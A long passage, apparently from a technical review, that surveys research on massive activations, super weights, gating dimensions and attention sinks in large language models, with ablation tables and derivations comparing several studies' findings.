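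None of the outlier dimensions that the *LLM.int8()* criterion identifies in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B contains a massive activation. This almost follows from the definitions, because an outlier dimension must be large on at least 6% of tokens, or about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096, while LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on at most two. A dimension could meet both criteria only if it were also large on many ordinary tokens, so the lack of overlap shows that dimensions 1415 and 2533 are not unusually large on most of the text.

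### Setting the values to zero or to their averages

Sun, Chen and colleagues edited the hidden state once, at the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the network run normally. Since later layers add little to those dimensions, this one edit removes the massive activations from nearly the whole network.

The averages are over 100 texts from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and the models were tested on other data. The table gives perplexity on three collections (encyclopedia articles, web pages and books) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

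| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
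| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests offer two answer choices and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. Neither model does better than that when its massive activations are set to zero. The infinite perplexity is probably a number that was too large to store. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B and measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText, which is still a complete collapse.

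Zeroing the same number of values of about median size did no damage, but this control changes each value by only about 0.2, while zeroing the massive activations changes them by hundreds or thousands. Mean ablation, which sets each massive activation to its mean, is a better comparison because it makes larger changes than the control, and it also did no harm. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so mean ablation often changed it by more than 100, which is hundreds of times the median magnitude.

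Setting the four values to zero damages the model, but fixing them at their means does not. The damage therefore comes from zero being the wrong constant, because the later layers work properly only when these values are close to what they were during training. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing, as opposed to deletion.

The mean ablation leaves several possibilities open, however. It kept each massive activation on its original token, so it did not test whether later layers use the position of the second pair, which moves with the first period or line break. It also changed only two of each spike token's 4,096 dimensions. And an average over thousands of tokens can hide an effect that matters on only a few of them.

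### How RMSNorm makes a spike token nearly constant

The other 4,094 dimensions turn out to matter little to the next block because of RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its root mean square. Suppose a token has the two average values from LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, in its spike dimensions. The remaining values are too small to affect the denominator noticeably, so it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

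After the division, the two large values become about 55 and −32.5, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. If every value in the token had a magnitude of about 0.2, the denominator would be about 0.2, and the same value would become about 1. The spike token's own content therefore reaches the next block at less than a two-hundredth of its usual strength. RMSNorm then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, but the weights are the same for every token.

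The division also removes most of the variation between texts. The second-largest activation averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0, so, like the largest, it varies by about 5.5% of its size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the massive activations on a token grow and shrink together, in nearly fixed ratios. If both values are 5.5% larger than average, so is the denominator, and the results are again 55 and −32.5. Even a token with values of only 802 and −477 in the same dimensions would give almost the same vector, with about 55 and −33 in those dimensions. Mean ablation is harmless because it removes differences that the next normalization would have cancelled anyway.

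Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the cosine similarities between spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B varied before the feed-forward block that adds the massive activations and approached 1.0 after it. Two enormous values in a fixed ratio would produce this result whatever the other dimensions contained, just as a single large dimension dominates the cosine in BERT. So the similarity does not show that the token's content is gone. The content is still in the residual stream at its original size, and normalization no longer suppresses it once the late layers cancel the spikes. The model may well need it then, because it has to predict the second token of a text from the final state of the first.

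Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, measured how much the whole normalized vector varies across texts. In LLaMA2-7B, each dimension of a spike token had a variance of about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. They also replaced the spike token with a stored average and report that performance on their tests did not suffer. This is a stronger test than fixing two values per token, since it also removes whatever the other dimensions contributed. It does not show that all spike tokens are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues propose that a model can have several such constant vectors, with each spike token matching one of them. Which vector appears could indicate to later layers, for instance, whether the token is a delimiter.

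The loss of content may also explain why massive activations tend to occur on periods and line breaks. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that these tokens are suitable for storing a constant because they carry little meaning that could be lost. Attention may also copy what meaning they have to other tokens in the first few layers, before the spikes appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that making the spike tokens' hidden states less rigid improved performance on several tasks, so this arrangement is not necessarily the best one for the model.

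### A constant can have a varying effect

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the same two dimensions of LLaMA2-7B in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. They argue that the constant massive activations help each attention head scale its output up or down according to the context, rather than working as a fixed bias. Heads put between 20% and 95% of their attention weight on the spike tokens, depending on the head and the attending token. The spike tokens' value vectors are small, so when a head gives them 95% of its weight, only 5% is left for other tokens and the head's output shrinks.

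The mean ablation cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because it preserves the constant that both require. The accounts differ on whether that constant's effect on the attention output is also constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit constant vector added to each head's output, and it still developed massive activations. This is some evidence for An and colleagues' view, because it suggests that massive activations do more than add a constant.

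Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue instead that massive activations make small changes to the input less likely to change a network's computation. A neuron responds differently on either side of a threshold, and they propose that a very large activation pushes the network's internal states away from these thresholds. To test this, they zeroed the largest activations in three small models and attacked each model with small input changes designed to alter its predictions.

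In a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four activations lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. The share of predictions that survived the attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 57.3%. Zeroing the top four also raised the number of thresholds close to the input from 11.65 to 43.09, as the theory predicts. But zeroing gives the model values far outside its normal range, which may be enough to make it easy to disturb. Setting the activations to their means would be a better test, because this should preserve the robustness if the constant itself provides it.

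### Models that survive without their massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations are "fixed but important biases in LLMs", but the only language models they had run the ablations on were LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Owen and colleagues repeated the ablations on 18 models. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. The table gives the WikiText perplexity of the other 17, ordered by how much damage zeroing the activations did.

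| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
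| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

(For these runs, Owen and colleagues put a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that carries no text, in front of each input. Sun, Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.)

Six models collapse, and in three more the perplexity rises 10- to 25-fold. In the remaining eight it rises by at most 11%. For some of these eight, perplexity rises more on books, from 16.56 to 21.01 for Gemma-3-1B and from 9.87 to 11.86 for Falcon-2-11B, but both models still work. Phi-2 is weak evidence either way because its perplexity was already twice that of the much smaller GPT-2.

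The figures for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B also support the spoofing explanation. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand. Zeroing raises both models' perplexity far above that, so it must have made them assign high probability to wrong tokens.

Owen and colleagues found no clear marker that separates the models that collapse from those that survive. LLaMA-3.2-1B collapses, but Gemma-3-1B, which is similar in size, does not. Most models with an older type of feed-forward block survive, but Falcon-7B has this type and its perplexity rises tenfold. Models with the newer, gated type appear in both groups. The best predictor they found is how the massive activations change across layers. Models tend to collapse if these activations appear suddenly, stay level and then vanish, as in LLaMA2-7B,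 but Gemma-7B collapses without following this pattern.

The pattern might partly come from the method, because Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only where they first appear. This removes them permanently in LLaMA2-7B, but in Falcon-2-11B the largest activation rises in several steps over the middle layers, and in OPT and Phi-2 it builds up gradually. Later layers in these models may have replaced what the edit removed. This can't be the full explanation, since the values also keep growing in Gemma-3-4B, whose perplexity rose 25-fold. Zeroing the values at every layer would show which of the eight models can work without them.

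Setting the massive activations to their means left WikiText perplexity unchanged to two decimal places in all 14 models outside the Gemma 3 family. This supports the claim that massive activations are constant only in models where zeroing them raises perplexity. OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.99 whether its massive activations are intact, set to their means or set to zero, so replacing them with their means can't show whether they vary. For such models, testing whether the values are constant requires measuring their spread directly.

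In Gemma-3-4B, fixing the values at their averages did slight harm, raising WikiText perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00 when the beginning-of-sequence token was left out. Massive activations in this model also occur on words inside the text, but Owen and colleagues used only two sets of averages, one for the first token and one for all later tokens. The small increase in perplexity could mean that the values carry some information, or that one set of averages for all later tokens was too crude.

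The 2024 conclusion therefore holds firmly for some models, including the LLaMA models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, where the values are both critical and replaceable by constants. It does not hold for language models in general. Even where zeroing the massive activations does little harm, the token that carries them can be essential. Setting Gemma-2-9B's massive activations to zero raises its perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09. Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token, which also eliminates the massive activations, raises it to 122.60.

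## The weights and layers that produce massive activations

A few very large weights in an early layer produce the massive activations. In LLaMA-7B, setting one of these weights to zero makes the model write gibberish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) located this weight and called it a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

### Finding one weight among seven billion

The super weight sits in a feed-forward block. In most recent models, this block takes the normalized vector $x$ of one token, computes a longer list of intermediate values $z_i$, and turns that list into one output $y_k$ for each dimension $k$ of the residual stream:

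$$z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(v_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x), \qquad y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,z_i$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $u_i$ are rows of two weight matrices, and $D$ is a third matrix, the down-projection. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. This design is called SwiGLU.

Each output is a sum of many products. If one product is far larger than the rest, its intermediate value and its weight are probably both outliers. Yu and colleagues therefore run a single prompt and record the largest intermediate value and the largest output in every layer. In LLaMA-7B, both spike in the same early layer, at intermediate index 7003 and output index 3968, so the super weight is $D_{3968,7003}$. They set this weight to zero and repeat the search until the spikes are mostly gone.

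The table shows the damage in LLaMA-7B. The accuracy is an average over seven tests.

| Change to the model | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211.11 | 763.65 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 720.57 | 476.23 | 50.09% |

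Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, zeroing the super weight lowered accuracy from 73.51% to 0.52%.

Zeroing the super weight also shrank the massive activation by 75%, so the weight helps cause it. To test whether this shrinkage explains all the damage, Yu and colleagues kept the weight at zero and restored the activation to its original value. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because on two of the seven tests the restored model's score matches the intact model's to the second decimal, which is implausible for a model with a perplexity of 720. Over the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. Measured by the loss on WikiText, it is about 10%.

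The remaining damage may come from other tokens. The super weight multiplies intermediate value 7003 for every token, so zeroing the weight changes dimension 3968 throughout the text. Restoring one value may also have left a second spike uncorrected, since LLaMA2-7B, at least, has two spike tokens in any text with a period or line break.

Yu and colleagues list the coordinates of super weights in other models. The one in LLaMA2-7B writes to dimension 2533, and the one in LLaMA2-13B writes to dimension 4743. Both dimensions hold massive activations. Most of the models have at most three super weights. The list includes one about three quarters of the way through OLMo-7B, although Yu and colleagues describe super weights as always lying in an early layer.

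They also propose that the super weight's function is to suppress common words. Across 500 prompts, removing it from LLaMA-7B roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. However, BERT also predicted common words more often when its outlier dimensions were disabled, probably because it could no longer use the context. The shift in LLaMA-7B may therefore be a symptom of the damage rather than evidence of the weight's function.

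### Large weights that do not matter

The published coordinates of the super weights have held up in an independent test. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed these weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. They also ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest jumps every time, which supports the view that these jumps don't depend on the text.

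In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size alone, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. The result shows more directly that size is a poor way to find super weights, because a large weight has a large effect only when it multiplies a large intermediate value. One of the five models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, so a search for jumps in the activations might well have found a critical weight there.

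Subramanian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, which lowered accuracy on a four-choice science test from 60.65% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections instead raised it to 64.18%. Adjusting large weights on their own is thus harmful, perhaps because the rest of the network depends on their present values. However, the team picked these weights by size, so most of them were probably not super weights in the original sense.

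The size of a dimension also doesn't reliably predict how much removing it will harm the model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One of its dimensions is large at every position, up to five times as large as the next largest. Removing it made the model repeat itself endlessly whatever the prompt, while removing the largest dimension of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems. LLaDA's dimension is an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation, and it resembles a learned constant. Removing it cannot show whether it is a constant, for the same reason that zero ablation could not in BERT.

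### The rows that feed the super weight

A super weight needs a large intermediate value to multiply. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) studied the rows $v_i$ and $u_i$ that produce such values. They gave each model a beginning-of-sequence token, found the largest intermediate values in the layer where massive activations originate, and called the corresponding rows massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five values contain 40,960 weights, about 0.0005% of the model.

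They then compared zeroing these rows with zeroing all the other rows of the same two matrices, which removes thousands of times more weights.

| Model | Rows set to zero | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.75 | 73.0% |
| | Top five | 104.57 | 39.4% |
| | All but the top five | 10.15 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 2.68 | 80.1% |
| | Top five | 11,135.81 | 38.9% |
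| | All but the top five | 3.47 | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | None | 1.41 | 81.3% |
| | Top five | 1,785.56 | 38.1% |
| | All but the top five | 2.47 | 76.4% |

In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row was nearly enough to preserve accuracy. Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. A more modest reading is that this particular feed-forward block's only essential function is to produce massive activations.

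Gemma-2 is an exception. Its accuracy did not noticeably fall even when Oh's team completely zeroed both matrices in that layer. Gemma-2 models normalize each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one block can add.

Each layer of Mixtral-8x7B has eight feed-forward blocks, or experts, and a router chooses two of them for each token. In the layer that produces the model's massive activations, the router sends the beginning-of-sequence token almost entirely to one expert. Zeroing the top 50 massive weights in that expert lowered accuracy considerably but did not destroy the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many openly available mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on very few experts.

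Further training can make a model less dependent on its massive weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps using a method called DoRA, while randomly zeroing entries in these rows with a probability that started at 80% and gradually decreased. Zeroing the top three afterwards lowered average accuracy from 76.4% to 72.7%, compared with a drop from 76.1% to 40.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the same random zeroing was used with LoRA, a more common method, accuracy still fell to 47.7%.

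### Writing, carrying and cancelling

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations block by block through whole networks. They found that one or two early blocks write the values into the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them. The table numbers blocks from 1, with odd numbers for attention blocks and even numbers for feed-forward blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2.

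| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that write | Blocks that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In all six models, only feed-forward blocks write the massive activations, but attention blocks often help cancel them. In Qwen3-14B, a single attention block does all the cancelling.

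Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, approximate the model's modules with matrices and attribute the late drop in massive activations to negative eigenvalues. For example, if a block has an eigenvalue of −0.9 in the direction of the massive activations, it adds −0.9 times their value to the residual stream, which leaves a tenth of it.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

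Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the writing step by simplifying the SwiGLU formula. For spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B, they found that SiLU changes the values $v_i\cdot x$ only slightly, so they replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(v_i\cdot x)$ with $v_i\cdot x$. The output in dimension $k$ becomes

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(v_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\,x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,v_i u_i^\top$$

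Each term now contains $x$ twice, so doubling $x$ quadruples the output. Since $x^\top U_k x$ and $x^\top U_k^\top x$ are the same number, one can replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \frac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and

$$x^\top S_k\,x = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot x)^2$$

In the dimensions that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s$ is its eigenvector, the sum reduces to about $\lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2$. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions (its learned weights can be counted as part of the matrices that follow). If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, then $s\cdot x = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, and

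$$y_k \approx \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$$

The last line of the published derivation gives $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$ instead, which does not follow from the squared projection in the line before it. With 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 over random directions, so a typical random vector gives an output of about $\lambda$. A vector that points exactly along $s$ gives 4,096$\lambda$, not the 64$\lambda$ that the published last line implies. Normalization fixes the input's length, but its direction alone can still raise the output several thousandfold.

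This formula explains several facts about massive activations. Few dimensions have such a large eigenvalue, so few dimensions are affected. These dimensions have nearly the same trigger direction $s$, so they spike together. The ratio between two massive activations is the ratio of their eigenvalues, whatever the angle, so it hardly varies between spike tokens. Because a square is never negative, a massive activation always has the same sign as its eigenvalue.

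The same formula covers the super weight. Suppose one weight $D_{ki}$ is very large and the corresponding rows $v_i$ and $u_i$ point in the same direction. A single term then dominates $U_k$. The trigger direction is the direction of those rows, and the eigenvalue is $D_{ki}$ times the product of their lengths. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries of $D$ with nearly parallel rows in LLaMA2-7B. Setting such an entry to zero removes the dominant term, so the massive activation shrinks.

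SwiGLU makes this amplification efficient but is not necessary for it, since models the same team trained with other feed-forward blocks also developed massive activations.

### Why first tokens and delimiters trigger it

A token becomes a spike token only if its vector lies close to the trigger direction when it reaches the amplifier. Over 98% of vocabulary items become spike tokens at the start of a text. Because the first token can attend only to itself, every head applies its value and output matrices to that token's normalized vector. Together, the heads act as a single matrix that is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this matrix turns the vector towards the trigger direction. At later positions, attention mixes in other tokens, so the result depends on the text.

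A fixed matrix usually gives different outputs for different inputs, so the matrix being fixed does not explain why nearly all tokens end up in the same direction. Its outputs must also be strongly biased towards the trigger direction. The few tokens that end up elsewhere are mostly rare characters whose starting vectors have hardly changed from their random initial values. This suggests that training gives ordinary starting vectors a shared component, which the matrix then turns towards the trigger direction.

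Delimiters reach a similar state by attending mostly to themselves. The starting vectors of periods and line breaks are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm's learned weights. Their largest values therefore get the largest weights, which makes the vectors unusually long after normalization. A longer vector can raise a token's attention score with itself more than its scores with other tokens, because the query and key in the self-score are both computed from that vector. In many heads, the delimiter then receives almost no information from the preceding text, and the same fixed matrices apply as for a first token.

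Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the first-position effect only in Llama and Qwen models. Oh and colleagues examined an example in Mistral-7B where the massive activations were on the first period instead of the first token. When they prepended a beginning-of-sequence token, it acquired massive activations and the period lost them. Whether a delimiter has massive activations can therefore depend on what comes before it. Wang et al. also found that initial and later tokens reach their large values through different computations, so the resemblance between first tokens and delimiters may not hold in detail.

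### A single input dimension as a switch

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the step that replaces SiLU with its input. They compared the list of values $v_i\cdot x$ for first tokens in six models with the same list after SiLU, using cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths. Both would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length after SiLU, relative to before |
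|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that only LLaMA2-7B roughly meets the assumption. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the derivation for that model and noted that other models differ in the details. In QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU removes most of the vector. The growth could still be quadratic, however, because the massive activation may depend only on a few intermediate values that SiLU leaves unchanged.

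Mao's team propose an alternative that also leads to a quadratic formula. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, they looked at the normalized vector entering the feed-forward block of the second layer. In one example, dimension 894 was 8.8 at the first token, while every other dimension was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, dimension 894 was between about −0.8 and 1. They call dimension 894 a gating channel, meaning a dimension that switches the massive activations on.

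When $x$ has a large positive value $c$ in dimension 894, the product $v_i\cdot x$ is roughly $c$ times $v_i$'s weight in that dimension. SiLU leaves this product almost unchanged if the weight is positive and maps it to nearly zero if the weight is negative. The product $u_i\cdot x$ is also roughly proportional to $c$, so every intermediate value either grows like $c^2$ or stays comparatively small, and the block's output approaches $c^2$ times a fixed combination of columns of $D$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in that combination, and it already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few huge entries. In LLaMA2-7B, the gating dimension is 310 and two columns dominate. One of them, column 7890, contains the super weight.

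The two accounts are nearly the same if the trigger direction $s$ points along a single dimension, since $\lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2$ is then $\lambda c^2$. They differ on negative values. Reversing the vector doesn't change the result in the formula of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whereas in Mao's formula SiLU blocks one of the two directions. Consistent with this, the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B disappeared when Mao's team set the first token's value to −25. Three of the team's six models have the opposite orientation and produce massive activations when the value is strongly negative.

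Mao and colleagues tested whether a large value in dimension 894 is enough to produce massive activations by feeding random vectors into the block. Massive activations appeared when they swapped the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they swapped it into dimension 0 or 1742. Because the vectors represented no text, this is good evidence that the block responds to the dimension itself.

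Another experiment by Mao's team suggests that the first token doesn't need a large value in dimension 894 to trigger massive activations. They fed ten sentences into LLaMA-3.2-1B, changed only that value, and measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer. Normally it received 89% of the attention on average. This share stayed the same for any value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below. They report that the massive activations persist together with the high attention, although their example is at +25. If the activations also persist at zero, the rest of the first token's vector must be enough to trigger them, even though a strongly negative value in dimension 894 can switch them off.

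### One layer or several

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives a different account, in which both the normalization and the feed-forward block contribute to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, these first appear on the first token in layer 7. Before that layer, RMSNorm enlarges all tokens to a similar extent. In layer 7, the first token's largest values fall in dimensions where RMSNorm has large learned weights, so its vector becomes much longer than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. The paper concludes that the feed-forward block is the main source and that the normalization regulates the activations' size. This may be the same process Mao and colleagues observed, because they measured the value of 8.8 directly after the corresponding normalization in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

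The paper reports such a layer in models of several sizes and families, but some models have more than one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two blocks that write massive activations are in layers 4 and 5. LLaMA-30B also has super weights in two layers, and Owen and colleagues saw the largest activation in Falcon-2-11B rise in several steps.

The paper tested how much the later layers depend on this fixed vector by zeroing the first token's most heavily weighted dimensions before each later attention block. Zeroing a tenth of all dimensions raised the average score on five tests from 64.43 to 64.91. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.89, but a model fine-tuned under that condition reached 62.24, so training removed most of the dependence, as it did with the massive weights.

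### An explanation without a concept

Interpretability researchers can rarely describe part of a language model as precisely as they can describe the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. They can identify the block that writes these activations, the weight involved (row 2533, column 7890), the input dimension that helps to trigger them, and the block that cancels them. They can also predict which tokens will spike, in which dimensions, and with which signs. Accounts still differ on the role of SiLU and on how much one input dimension contributes, but these are disagreements about arithmetic that further measurements could settle.

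None of these steps involves a concept. Mao's team used sequences of five random tokens from the vocabulary, often from different languages, and the first token still developed massive activations. If a researcher collected the texts in which intermediate value 7890 is largest, they would presumably find that the texts shared nothing except a first token or a delimiter where the value peaks. The search would show where the value is large, but not that later layers depend on the constant it helps to write.

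## The first token as an attention sink

Nearly any token becomes a spike token when it comes first in a text, and many attention heads in most layers then give it a large share of their attention weight. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to explain why language models fail on long texts as soon as the first tokens leave the attention window.

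### What breaks when the first tokens leave

A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Window attention limits the size of this cache by keeping only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested window attention in Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with a cache of 1,024 tokens. They then tried keeping the first four tokens along with the 1,020 most recent ones, a method they call StreamingLLM. In a third run, they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks.

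| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First four and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The third run separates the effects of position and meaning. The line breaks contain nothing from the book, but they restore almost all of the performance, so the model depends on having tokens in the first positions rather than on those particular words. However, delimiters are the tokens most prone to massive activations after the first token, so line breaks are not a neutral replacement. Random words would have been a better control, though they would probably restore performance too, since nearly any token becomes a spike token in first position.

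Another of Xiao's comparisons supports the same reading. One can run the most recent tokens through the model again as if they were a new text, instead of reusing their stored keys and values. This is slow, but it works about as well as StreamingLLM, even though the original first tokens are gone. The oldest remaining token now attends only to itself and can become a new sink. Under window attention, the same token's key and value were computed when it was in the middle of a text. The model therefore needs a token that it has processed as a first token, and it matters little which one.

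The first tokens also don't work as a memory of the text. Xiao's team joined science questions into one long stream and tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. Its accuracy was 3.58% with window attention and 71.34% with StreamingLLM, compared with 71.25% when it was given each question separately. But when they tested a related model on lines further back in the text, accuracy fell from 75.3% at a distance of 1,840 tokens to zero at 2,300, which is beyond the 2,048 tokens in the cache. This is expected because the first token can attend only to itself and so cannot store anything about later text.

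Losing the first tokens harms some models much more than others. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books, with the total cache size held constant for each model.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
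| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

The positions of a model's other sinks may explain part of this. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only on the first token and the first period or line break. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only on the first token in MPT. In both models, every sink therefore eventually leaves the window. In Falcon-40B, massive activations also occur on later delimiters and some common words. If Falcon-7B is similar, its window nearly always contains another sink.

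Llama-2-7B is the only one of the four that clearly benefits from keeping more than one token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it learned to use several tokens as sinks because its training texts did not all begin with the same token. Another possibility is that the first four tokens sometimes include the period or line break that serves as this model's second sink.

### How the sink attracts attention

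For a query $q$ and keys $k_i$, a head's scores $s_i$ and attention weights $p_i$ are

$$s_i = \frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. Suppose that the sink has a score of +4 and 999 other tokens have a score of −4. The sink's exponential is about 54.6, while each of the others is about 0.0183, which makes 18.3 in total. The sink's share is then

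$$\frac{54.6}{54.6+18.3}\approx 75\%$$

Only the difference of 8 between the scores matters, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights. The sink works as a default that a strong match can override. If another token is relevant and scores +6, it gets about 85% of the weight and the sink's share falls to about 11%.

The example also shows why removing the sink does so much damage. Without it, the 999 other tokens share 100% of the weight instead of 25%. Their relative weights stay the same, but their contribution to the head's output quadruples. This happens in many heads at once, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training. Because this can happen without any loss of information about the text, the damage is probably spoofing rather than deletion in Li and Janson's terms, as it was for massive activations.

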